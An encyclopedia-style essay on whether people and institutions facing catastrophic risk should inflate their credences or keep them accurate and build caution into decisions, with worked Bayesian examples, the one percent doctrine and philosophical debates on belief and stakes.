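# Deliberately pessimistic beliefs in the face of catastrophic risk

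## What it means to bias a belief rather than a choice

Pessimistic updating means raising one's credence in a bad outcome above what the evidence supports because the outcome would be so severe. A credence is how confident someone is in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A person or institution facing a possible catastrophe could seek protection this way, or could keep its credences accurate and be cautious only in its actions. The two policies can look identical from the outside. For example, a laboratory may shut down an experiment because its staff overestimate the danger, or because they estimate it correctly and consider even a small risk unacceptable.

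### The one percent doctrine

A famous American counter-terrorism policy shows how easily biasing a belief can be confused with biasing a choice. In November 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting in Kandahar between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's reaction in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same name. If there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida to get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

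On its face, the doctrine changes how officials respond to a threat without changing what they believe about it. An official could follow it exactly while still thinking the chance was only 1%. Suskind read it that way too, and complained that it separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had mostly kept together. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* makes the same point more sharply, describing "mere suspicion" as the new standard for acting.

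Analysis may suffer even when nobody inflates a probability. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as certain, and concludes that the doctrine served to justify ignoring unwanted analysis, since nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening. Jeremy Waldron applied this to Iraq in the London Review of Books in 2008. People who sincerely thought Saddam Hussein might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance at perhaps one in three or one in five, and hardly any of them as low as 1%. Under the doctrine, it made no difference which estimate was right, because the probability stopped mattering once it passed 1%.

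### How evidence and stakes combine

Some arithmetic makes the distinction exact. Let D be the claim that an experiment is dangerous, and let E be a warning sign. The likelihood ratio of E is how many times more probable E is if D is true than if D is false. If E appears in 80% of dangerous experiments and 20% of safe ones, its likelihood ratio is 4.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The probability of D given E equals P(E | D) × P(D) ÷ P(E), and the probability of not-D given E has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the rule in terms of odds, the odds of a claim being its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

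odds of D after the sign = odds of D before the sign × likelihood ratio

This formula has no term for how bad it would be if D were true. The stakes enter later, when the agent chooses an act. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and on the usual account a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Weather forecasters have a simple model of how that works for precautions. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers someone who can pay a cost C to protect against an event that would otherwise bring a loss L. Paying means losing C whatever happens. Not paying means losing L if the event comes, so if the event has probability q, the average loss is q × L. Protection is the cheaper course when q × L is greater than C, which gives

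threshold probability = C ÷ L

or the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts. The ratio varies a good deal from one trade to another. Richardson cites studies that put it at 0.03 for raisin drying, between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchardists and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A 5% forecast of the weather each of them fears should therefore send the raisin growers to cover their fruit and leave the gritting lorries in the depot. Richardson's advice is to give everyone the same calibrated forecasts, meaning forecasts whose probabilities match how often the events occur, and to let each user apply a threshold of their own.

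Suppose that stopping an experiment costs 5 and removes a risk of losing 1,000. The threshold probability is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. Before any warning, the staff put the danger at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. A warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 then raises the odds to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. The expected loss from carrying on is about 4, which is less than the 5 it costs to stop, so the staff continue the experiment.

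Either a change in the staff's beliefs or a change in the stakes could stop the experiment. If the staff treat the sign as though its likelihood ratio were 16, the odds become 16 to 999 and the probability rises to about 1.6%, well over the threshold. If instead the evidence stays the same but the loss at stake doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%. The staff's credence is still 0.4%, but it now exceeds the threshold, so the experiment stops.

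To justify stopping the original experiment without biasing the belief, the sign would need a likelihood ratio above the threshold odds (1 to 199) divided by the prior odds (1 to 999), or about 5. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the same condition for warning systems in general. A warning's likelihood ratio is the system's hit rate (the share of real events it catches) divided by its false alarm rate (the share of non-events for which it sounds). Heeding the warnings beats never acting, on average, only if this ratio is large enough, and the rarer the event, the larger it has to be.

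By the same arithmetic, Cheney's rule is right that a 1% chance of a loss as large as a nuclear attack is ample reason to take precautions, since many of them cost far less than 1% of what they would save. But the rule treats that 1% chance as a certainty, which would justify spending far more. In the experiment above, it would be worth paying up to 10 to remove a 1% danger and up to 1,000 to remove a certain one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Worst-Case Scenarios* Waldron was reviewing, makes the corresponding criticism that the doctrine does not say enough about the bad consequences of the response. In Iraq those included the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

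### Four things that can be biased

"Err on the side of caution" may be advice about a credence, a full belief, a reported figure or a decision rule. A bias in one need not lead to a bias in the others.

Pessimistic updating in the strict sense changes the credence. It multiplies the right-hand side of the odds formula by an extra factor k, greater than 1 (4 in the example), which depends on how bad D would be and not on evidence about whether D is true. The closest proposal in the literature on precaution, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is to assign a harmful effect a higher probability than one would in other circumstances on the same evidence. The article traces the idea to the German philosopher Hans Jonas and his "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones.

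Where the fourfold inflation is applied also matters, because overreading evidence compounds with each warning and a pessimistic prior does not. After a single warning, inflating the prior odds or the likelihood ratio gives the same 1.6%. After two independent warnings of strength 4, honest updating gives about 1.6%, and the experiment rightly stops. Someone who inflated the prior once reaches 6%, while someone who counts each warning as 16 reaches 20% and will be close to certain after a few more.

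A full belief takes a claim to be true, while a credence gives it a probability. Martin Peterson's *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007) separates precaution about what doctors and other decision makers do from precaution about what they fully believe, and defends the second. According to Elkin's *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* (2021), Peterson's rules for cases where experts disagree make it permissible to believe a claim if at least some experts believe it, and obligatory only if all of them do. So a health official could believe that a drug is harmful because one expert in ten does, without assigning a probability to the harm. Elkin objects that these rules ignore how confident the experts are. If two equally reliable experts have credences of 0.3 and 0.9 that a treatment works, Elkin would have the official keep both numbers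 rather than average them or choose one.

Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, applies the idea to legislatures. His principle concerns what a legislature should believe when the science is incomplete, and he leaves open what it should then do. This is nearly the reverse of Cheney's rule, which prescribed the response without addressing belief.

Pessimism can also enter through the reported figure. A safety officer can have a credence of 0.4% and write 1.6% in the report to the director. This is a conservative estimate, one deliberately set above the best estimate. It doesn't distort the director's beliefs if the director knows about the margin. Otherwise, the director ends up with an inflated credence that the officer never had, and may add a further margin. Toxicologists do something similar when they divide a dose that proved acceptable in animals,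 usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing defaults like this with judgments about what a substance does.

Finally, one can put all of the caution in the decision rule, either by lowering the threshold for action or by planning as though the worst were true. Philosophers call the second approach acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (Lynch, 2022) uses the standard example from Michael Bratman. A man planning a construction project has a range of possible costs from each subcontractor. To decide whether he can afford to do the whole job at once, he assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range, because running out of money halfway would be much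 worse than having some left over. He would reason differently if he were offered a bet on the actual total. Cheney's "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response" describes acceptance almost explicitly.

Some treat acceptance as a state of mind separate from belief, but Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, explains the builder's case using only ordinary beliefs and desires. The builder believes that the top price is unlikely but possible and that it would ruin him, and he wants to avoid ruin. This account may well be simpler. The dispute hardly matters here, because on both accounts the builder does not believe that he will be charged the top price.

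Bratman's bet is a useful test of whether an officer has biased a belief or a choice. Suppose the experiment has stopped, and someone asks the safety officer for fair odds on a small side bet about whether it was dangerous. An officer who kept the credence at 0.4% and lowered the threshold will quote about 250 to 1 against, while one who counted the sign as 16 will quote about 62 to 1.

Without a test of this sort, it is hard to tell whether someone has biased a belief or only a choice. Some psychologists hold that people need less evidence to believe a claim when wrongly rejecting it would have serious consequences for them. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of Gordon, a CIA officer suspected of being a double agent, whose colleagues lean towards thinking him guilty because trusting a traitor would put them at risk. Lynch replies that the colleagues may well believe Gordon is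 probably innocent but treat him as guilty to be safe. On his view, the consequences of a mistake are a good reason to accept a claim but a very odd reason to believe it. He admits he cannot rule out that thinking about the consequences shifts the belief without serving as a reason for it.

### Caution that needs no distorted credence

Acting on a small probability is not pessimistic updating. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives the example of a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs a dollar. Anyone who takes the gamble will probably lose the dollar, but they are right to take it because it is worth about $99 on average. Similarly, a walker can be right to step around something long and dark on a forest path while thinking it is most likely a stick.

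A walker's mind may instead distort the evidence itself. In one model, each person receives a signal of danger or safety and updates by Bayes' rule, but some people perceive danger signals more often than they realise. Suppose a walker thinks her signals are right 80% of the time, so that a danger signal has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she in fact perceives danger half the time when there is none, the true ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and she is updating pessimistically without knowing it. One hypothesis is that evolution left people with biases like hers because missing a snake harmed our ancestors more than dodging a stick.

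When failing to act would be the worse error, people need less credence before they act, however they came by that credence. In the model, even a small difference in how bad the two errors are has a large effect. Participants in the experiment behaved as the model predicts, making more of the less serious errors to avoid the more serious ones. A prime meant to trigger a suspected bias towards seeing agents behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. One null result from one prime does not show that such biases are rare, but the findings do mean that a lot of cautious behaviour is poor evidence of distorted belief.

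Risk aversion is also distinct from biasing a belief. Richardson's threshold applies to a user who cares only about average expense over the long run, but many people reasonably give extra weight to very large losses. If losing 1,000 would close the laboratory for good, its director might count the loss as heavily as a richer laboratory would count a loss of 2,000, and stop the experiment at a credence of 0.4%. Stephenson works through a case with 30 daily forecasts, a hazard that strikes one day in 30, and protection that costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants the lowest average loss does best with warnings on about 8% of the safe days, while a user who wants to keep the worst monthly totals down does best with about 23%. Both can use the same forecasting system and believe the same probabilities.

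Correcting a known error is ordinary calibration, not bias. If a laboratory's records show that its staff have regularly rated signs like this one at a quarter of their true strength, the evidence supports a likelihood ratio of 16.

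## The case for keeping stakes out of probabilities

The most common objection to pessimistic updating is that it counts the stakes twice. The argument has three premises:

1. A credence should depend only on evidence about whether the claim is true, and the badness of an outcome is not evidence that it will happen.
2. The agent's utilities already include everything that is bad about the outcome.
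3. The agent chooses by combining credences with utilities, as in the expected-utility calculation.

If all three hold, raising the credence in an outcome because it would be bad counts its badness twice.

In the laboratory example, carrying on had an expected loss of about 4, and stopping had a loss of 5. Quadrupling the odds of danger raises the expected loss of carrying on to about 16. The staff would get practically the same result by keeping the credence at 0.4% and entering the loss as 4,000, but the loss is only 1,000. If they inflate every credence this way, they will stop any experiment whose honest probability of danger is above about 0.125%, which could mean losing 5 to avoid an expected loss of only 1.25.

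The statistician I. J. Good defended the first premise on grounds of ordinary usage. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, Good (2003) holds that the weight of evidence for a hypothesis should depend on probabilities and not on utilities, which are brought in when deciding how to act. Severity can still be evidence in special cases. For instance, a company has more reason to hide a worse defect, so its silence may be a worse sign when the possible defect is serious. Severity then affects the likelihood ratio in the ordinary way, and taking it into account is not pessimistic.

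The second premise is easier to doubt. The laboratory may have left out the harm to its neighbours, making the true loss 4,000. In that case, the inflated credence happens to produce the right decision. Correcting the loss estimate would produce the same decision without leaving the staff with a false belief that they might use in other decisions.

The argument works even if the third premise isn't exactly right. Someone who gives extra weight to very large losses has already included that weight in their decision rule, so they would count it twice if they also inflated their credence that such a loss will occur.

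Psychologists sometimes fail to distinguish cautious beliefs from cautious actions. Proponents of error management theory, which treats biases like the forest walker's as useful products of evolution, point out that someone who hears an object approaching does better to expect it too early than too late. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that it is even better to estimate the arrival correctly and get ready early. They allow that a biased estimate could help a creature that cannot form accurate ones.

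### Ramsey and Savage

The separation between belief and value goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" treats probabilities as individual people's degrees of belief, or credences. Ramsey wanted to work out both a person's credences and their utilities from their preferences. To avoid mistaking the person's wishes for beliefs, he began with an event that the person doesn't care about either way, which he called "ethically neutral". Suppose the person is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. Ramsey takes their credence in the event to be one half, and uses it to measure their utilities and then their other credences.

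The statistician Leonard Savage gave the separation its standard form in 1954. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains, Savage distinguishes states, which are ways the world might be that the person can't control (such as whether it rains), from outcomes, which are what the person cares about (such as getting wet). An act assigns an outcome to each state. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts meet certain conditions of coherence, that person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility, which is

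sum over states s of P(s) × U(outcome of the act in s)

where P is a probability function over states and U is a utility function over outcomes. Severity belongs to outcomes, so it appears in U and nowhere else.

A person who has always had an exaggerated credence in disaster can satisfy all of Savage's conditions, because they require coherence, not agreement with the evidence. But the conditions rule out some credences that change with the stakes. One condition is that if you would rather bet on one event than another, you should still prefer it when the prize changes. Someone who thinks an event is more likely whenever more money depends on it can violate this condition.

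### One credence serves many decisions

A laboratory may use the same probability to decide whether to stop an experiment, how often to inspect it and how much insurance to buy. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) defines the practical value of a set of credences, relative to a particular decision, as the utility of the option they lead the person to pick. By this definition, an inflated credence is harmless when it leads to the same choice as the uninflated one. With 1,000 at stake, inflating 0.4% to 1.6% changes the choice only for precautions that cost between about 4 and 16. If a precaution costs 5, the staff overpay by about 1, and if it costs 15, by about 11. The more decisions depend on the credence, the more likely the inflation is to change at least one of them.

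Inflation can also put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the safety office can remove only one of two hazards, each of which would cause a loss of 1,000. Their uninflated probabilities are 0.4% and 1%, so the expected losses are 4 and 10, and the office should remove the 1% hazard. If a nervous team has inflated the 0.4% to 1.6%, the office removes the less likely hazard and is left with an expected loss of 10 instead of 4.

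The office could avoid this mistake by inflating both probabilities by the same factor, since 1% would then become 3.9% and still be the higher of the two. But pessimistic updating inflates a probability more the worse the outcome is, so it can rank hazards of different sizes in the wrong order even when everyone applies it consistently. Suppose the other hazard has a probability of 2% and would cause a loss of 500, and the office inflates only for losses above 500. The honest expected losses are again 4 and 10, but the office again calculates 16 and 10. A regulator's priorities can go wrong in the same way if only some of its estimates include safety margins.

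A probability inflated to guard against one error can also distort a later decision in which the opposite error is worse. A doctor might double their estimate of the odds that a patient has a tumour, because missing one would be terrible. If the doctor then uses the same estimate to decide whether to operate, the patient might die in an unnecessary operation. The doctor can't shift one estimate in both directions, but can set a lower threshold for ordering a scan than for operating.

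### What bias does to learning

Evidence can correct a pessimistic prior fairly quickly. In the example, the warning sign is absent from 20% of dangerous experiments and 80% of safe ones, so its absence divides the odds of danger by four. If the staff begin by quadrupling those odds, one test without the warning sign brings them to the odds that honest staff would have had before the test.

When staff overread every warning, the exaggeration compounds, and all-clears may never cancel it out. Suppose each warning should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 4 and each all-clear by 1/4, but the staff multiply by 16 for each warning. They start at a probability of 0.1% and get five warnings and five all-clears, all independent. Honest staff would multiply the odds by 4^5 × (1/4)^5, which is 1, and stay at 0.1%. The biased staff multiply them by 16^5 × (1/4)^5, which is 1,024. Their odds rise from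 1:999 to 1,024:999, a probability of about 51%. Another five of each would take them to 99.9%, although the evidence as a whole favours neither side.

The reason is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, so the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added. Alan Turing, who used the method to break German naval codes, measured weight in decibans, which are ten times the logarithm to base 10. A factor of 4 is about 6 decibans, so a warning should add 6 and an all-clear should subtract 6, but the biased staff add 12 for a warning and subtract only 6 for an all-clear.

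Whether the biased staff ever learn the truth depends on how accurate the test is. Ten tests of a safe experiment produce, on average, two warnings and eight all-clears. After those ten results, the biased staff divide the odds of danger by 256, so they become convinced that the experiment is safe, though more slowly than honest staff would.

With a weaker test, staff who exaggerate warnings can become convinced that a safe experiment is dangerous. Suppose warnings appear in 60% of dangerous experiments and 40% of safe ones. The true likelihood ratio is then 1.5 for a warning and 2/3 for an all-clear, but staff who quadruple the weight of warnings will use 6 instead of 1.5. In ten tests of a safe experiment, they will see about four warnings and six all-clears, and will multiply the odds of danger by about 114. After 20 such tests, they will put the probability of danger at about 93%, and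 further tests will make them more certain.

Uneven treatment of evidence can have this effect even without fear. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) models people who notice which way evidence points but not how strongly, and who ignore weak evidence. They then find support for some theories whether or not those theories are true. For example, some maternity nurses believe that more babies are born at full moon. A busy night under a full moon looks like strong evidence for this, while a busy night at any other time hardly counts against it. A nurse who understood how one-sided her evidence was would discount it.

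### Good's theorem on free information

Biased updating also removes the usual reason to want more evidence. In 1967, Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule should never expect to lose by looking at free information before choosing. His proof answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why a bettor should prefer a probability based on many facts about a horse to one based on a single fact, when each is correct relative to its own evidence.

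Others found the result before Good. Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, Savage proved one in 1954, and Torsell found a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The theorem compares two quantities. Let H range over the hypotheses, E over the possible results of an experiment and A over the available acts.

value of choosing now = max over A of [sum over H of P(H) × U(A, H)]

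value of looking first = sum over E of P(E) × max over A of [sum over H of P(H | E) × U(A, H)]

Someone who looks at the result before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of settling on one act for all of them. Looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now, because the person who looks can still pick the same act every time. It is worth more unless a single act is best whatever the result.

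Suppose the laboratory can run its warning test for free. Without the test, the staff carry on with an expected loss of 1, which is 0.1% of 1,000. Honest staff would carry on even after a warning, because 0.4% is below the 0.5% threshold, so the test doesn't change their expected loss. A better test might give a false alarm in only 5% of safe experiments. Its warnings would have a true ratio of 16, and honest staff would stop after a warning. They would lose 5 by stopping about one time in twenty and would still miss a fifth of the dangers, so their expected loss would fall to about 0.45.

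Now suppose the staff have the original test but count its warnings as 16. They stop after every warning. Warnings come about 20% of the time, so stopping loses them about 1 on average, and the dangers the test misses add 0.2. The free test has raised their expected loss from 1 to 1.2, so they would have done better to refuse it.

Good's result depends on how people expect to update. Before the test, honest staff expect their credence afterwards to average 0.1%, the same as it is now. The biased staff's credence will average about 0.34%, so an observer who knows their habits can predict, before anyone has seen a result, that they will become more worried on average.

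In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out the assumption that a person is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. He imagines a prisoner of the villain Khan who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason not to look at the result. Staff who know that they will overread a warning also violate the assumption, and are in a milder version of his position.

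Staff who don't know about their bias would see no reason to refuse the test. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2023) shows that having information always looks at least as good as having none when each choice is judged by the agent's own distorted beliefs. After a false alarm, the biased staff will think they had a narrow escape. Judged by the correct probabilities, however, overreacting to evidence can make free information arbitrarily harmful. Underreacting, where the credence moves in the right direction but not far enough, can waste information but can't make it worse than having none. The paper also proves that, among rules that distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and can always help in some decision.

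Even honest updaters don't have this guarantee under every theory of choice. It requires that running the experiment not spoil anything, and Skyrms describes a film in which Costello spoils a match by lighting it to make sure it is dry. Pettigrew notes that the guarantee can fail under some rival theories of choice, including ones that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that some rational inquiries are biased, so free evidence needn't help even someone who updates by Bayes' rule. Cautious decision rules can therefore have a version of this problem too, and Good's theorem is a weaker argument for someone who already rejects expected utility.

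### The cost in accuracy

The costs so far are practical, but an inflated credence also does worse as an estimate. A scoring rule gives a credence a penalty that depends on whether the event happens. The rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty by reporting their actual credence, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For a report of q, two standard examples are:

| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
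|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 1% and someone raises it to 10%. At 1%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01², or 0.0099. At 10%, it is 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.1², or 0.0180. The increase of 0.0081 is the square of the 0.09 change in credence. The expected logarithmic penalty more than doubles, from about 0.056 to about 0.127.

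Pettigrew also describes Graham Oddie's version of Good's theorem for accuracy, on which gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences. Pessimistic updating loses this guarantee too. In the free-test example, the honest staff's expected Brier penalty falls very slightly after the test, while the biased staff's rises by between 2% and 3%.

A defender of pessimism could reply that these scores ignore the fact that underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overestimating one. Suppose we multiply the penalty by 4 whenever the danger is real. Under either score, the best report then has four times the honest odds, so someone with a credence of 0.4% should report 1.6%. This is exactly pessimistic updating, but the weighted score is no longer proper, and the number it rewards is no longer an estimate of how likely the danger is. The extra weight also repeats what utilities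 already contribute when the staff choose. A score can count missed dangers more heavily and still reward honesty if it measures the losses that follow from acting on each credence. That score is proper even if the loss is 1,000 for a missed danger and 5 for a false alarm. The argument from accuracy therefore applies only to people who want their credences to be estimates of what is true, though people who pass probabilities on to others usually do.

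### Can anyone tell where belief ends?

The double-counting argument assumes there is a fact about how much of a person's caution comes from belief and how much from utility. The economist Jacques Drèze raised a problem for this assumption in 1961, and *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) sets it out in full. Savage's theorem picks out a unique probability function only if an outcome is worth the same in every state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this condition a "convention" that the axioms don't imply.

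Without the convention, almost any probabilities will fit. Take a person with probabilities P and utilities U, and let Q be any other probability function, provided that neither gives a state zero. Then define new utilities that vary with the state:

new utility of x in state s = U(x) × P(s) ÷ Q(s)

Multiplying this by Q(s) gives P(s) × U(x), as before. Every act keeps its expected utility, and the person makes all the same choices.

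A safety officer whose credence in danger is 0.4% would make the same choices as a colleague whose credence is 1.6%, but to whom everything that happens if the experiment is dangerous matters about a quarter as much. They would also quote the same odds on the side bet from the earlier example, about 250 to 1 against, if money would be worth only a quarter as much to the colleague after an accident.

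The problem extends to dangers that people seem to ignore. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we can't tell from people's choices whether they give a state zero probability or consider all outcomes in it equally good. Someone who doesn't prepare for a disaster may consider it impossible, or may think preparing would make no difference.

People's choices may not reveal whether they are pessimistic. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2017) shows that choices which satisfy all of Savage's axioms can also be described using probabilities that depend on an act's possible outcomes. These probabilities could be more pessimistic for some acts than for others, with different utilities offsetting the pessimism.

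One reply is to use evidence beyond a person's ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences that the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. Roughly, we could ask the officer how much she would pay for protection if she knew the chance of danger was 1%. If she would pay up to 10, she values the loss at 1,000. If she will actually pay only up to 4, her credence must be 0.4%.

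*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) says that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but that a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. A later version of that system, in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), compares preferences among acts with preferences among lotteries whose prizes are tied to particular states. These methods require asking people about situations they may never face, which is a serious drawback for economists who want to rely only on observed behaviour.

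Drèze's own solution applies where people can influence the event. Baccelli proves that such influence can be enough to identify their probabilities, under some restrictive assumptions. He also shows that some theories of choice other than expected utility let us identify the probabilities without it. He considers the problem unsolved for ordinary expected utility when people have no influence over events.

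A more direct reply is that beliefs can differ even when choices don't. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can yield the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On this view, the officer has a credence whether or not her bets reveal it. She can say what it is, and her colleagues can check how she reached it. If her notes show that she multiplied the odds by 16 because an accident would be terrible, she has counted the stakes twice.

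This seems a good reply for people and institutions that write their probabilities down. It is less convincing to someone who thinks a credence is just a pattern in a person's choices, for whom a 1.6% chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.4% chance of losing 4,000 may be two descriptions of the same attitude. Even on that view, pessimistic updating impairs learning. One can redescribe a fixed fourfold inflation of the probability as a larger loss, but if the inflation compounds with every warning, the loss itself would have to become four times as bad each time.

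## The case for letting stakes affect what one believes

The arguments so far treat an inflated credence as a mistake in reasoning. The English mathematician William Clifford thought it was also morally wrong to let anything except evidence shape a belief. In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, he imagines a shipowner who is about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. The owner doubts that she is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. According to teaching notes from Queensborough Community College, he reminds himself that she has sailed safely many times, that he believes in Providence and that he shouldn't distrust the builders. The ship sinks and everyone aboard dies. Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths, and would think him just as guilty if the ship had never sunk.

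Clifford's general rule was that it is "wrong always, everywhere and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. The Spectator, reviewing the essay that January, quoted his warning that a credulous society would "lose the habit of testing things". The warning also applies to believing in dangers, since a safety office that believes every alarm no longer tests them, and neither does an owner who dismisses every alarm. The shipowner only had to keep the doubts he already had and pay for an inspection, and he could do both without believing that his ship would sink.

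The American philosopher William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896). James argued that people may go beyond the evidence and believe what they hope is true only when the choice is live, forced and momentous, and the evidence can't settle it. In the text that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2* reprints, a live choice is between two hypotheses that the person could seriously believe. A choice is forced if declining to choose has the same effect as picking one side, and momentous if a great deal depends on it. Princeton University's course notes, *The Will to Believe*, give the example of a free year-long tour that one must accept on the spot.

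James also gave would-be knowers two commandments, to know the truth and to avoid error, which readers discuss in a philosophy forum's *April Reading*. These conflict, since a person could avoid all error by believing nothing but would have to believe everything to be sure of missing no truths. The evidence doesn't determine how to balance the two, which leaves room for stakes to matter.

James's argument applies to forced choices, so it usually doesn't justify a pessimist in believing what they fear. Staff may be forced to choose whether to shut down an experiment, but they usually don't have to choose whether to believe that it is dangerous, because they can have a credence of 0.4% that it is and act on that. James treated acting and believing alike because he measured belief by willingness to act. On that measure, people who buy fire insurance have some tendency to believe that their house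 will burn down, even though most are confident that it won't.

### Why high stakes favour suspending judgement

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes affect how much evidence a person needs before a belief is justified. The usual illustration is a pair of bank cases by the philosopher Keith DeRose, which Juzaszek quotes in full. In the first, DeRose and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon and see long queues. He suggests coming back on Saturday, since he found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Little depends on it, and when she wonders whether the bank might be closed, he says he knows it will be open. In the second, a large cheque will bounce unless they deposit their pay before Monday, and she points out that banks change their hours. He is still "as confident" as he was before, but now says he doesn't know, and goes in to check.

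DeRose used these cases to argue that the standard for counting as "knowing" something depends on context. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment draw a related conclusion, that you are justified in believing a claim only if you could rationally act as though it were true. On their view, the worse the consequences of being wrong, the more evidence you need.

The laboratory example shows how stakes affect what one may believe about a dangerous activity. With 1,000 at stake and a precaution that costs 5, the staff can reasonably act as though the experiment is safe if they are more than 99.5% confident that it is. After the warning they are 99.6% confident, so they may believe that it is safe. If the loss doubles to 2,000, the threshold rises to 99.75%, and they may no longer believe this. But they shouldn't believe that the experiment is dangerous either, since they still think there is only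 a 0.4% chance that it is. Similarly, DeRose doesn't come to believe that the bank will be closed. The staff should suspend judgement and stop the experiment anyway.

Some philosophers explain the bank cases without letting stakes affect justification. Juzaszek discusses Georgi Gardiner, who thinks a justified belief requires ruling out the relevant ways of being wrong, and that more of these become relevant as the stakes rise. Jaakko Hirvelä thinks people are never required to believe what their evidence supports, so they can suspend judgement for practical reasons even when belief would be justified. He also objects to versions of encroachment on which a belief can stop being justified even though the evidence hasn't changed. Juzaszek replies that Gardiner lets moral concerns influence which errors count as relevant, and that Hirvelä gives the rules of evidence too little authority. A pessimist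 gains nothing whoever is right, because high stakes make it harder to believe in safety on all of these accounts.

High stakes can also be a reason to look for more evidence. DeRose and Clifford's shipowner both had such a reason. In the encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, Munthe (2020) distinguishes asking how much we need to know before a decision is justifiable from asking which risks are acceptable given what we know. He connects the question of when to delay and learn more to the ethics of belief, and thinks it is especially pressing for existential risks. There may be something morally wrong with relying on information that one could have improved, but delay has drawbacks too.

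How much a test is worth depends on the stakes. The better of the two laboratory tests catches 80% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe experiments. With 1,000 at stake, it cuts the expected loss from 1 to about 0.45, so it is worth up to about 0.55. With 10,000 at stake, the staff would stop the experiment if they had no test, losing 5. The test cuts that expected loss to about 2.25, so it is worth up to about 2.75. With 100,000 at stake, continuing after an all-clear still carries an expected loss of about 21, compared with 5 for stopping, so the staff would stop whatever the result and the test is worth nothing. Higher stakes can therefore justify more inquiry up to a point, after which only a more accurate test would be useful.

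### Lowering the bar for believing in danger

A stronger version of encroachment could help the pessimist. Juzaszek credits Renée Bolinger with distinguishing cautious encroachment, on which high stakes always increase the evidence needed for belief, from robust encroachment, on which they sometimes reduce it. His example of robust encroachment is the view that people should initially believe someone who reports sexual violence, even without other evidence, because disbelief could do serious harm. If high stakes can reduce the evidence needed for that belief, perhaps they can do the same for the belief that a reactor will melt down.

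Adam Carter and Martin Peterson give a reason for lowering the standard of evidence as the possible damage increases. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, they point out that high stakes raise the standard for knowledge but seem to lower it for precaution. In a later reply to a critic, they imagine evidence that an experimental reactor will melt down, killing ten people in one case and ten billion in the other. It would be absurd to demand equally strong evidence in both cases before taking precautions.

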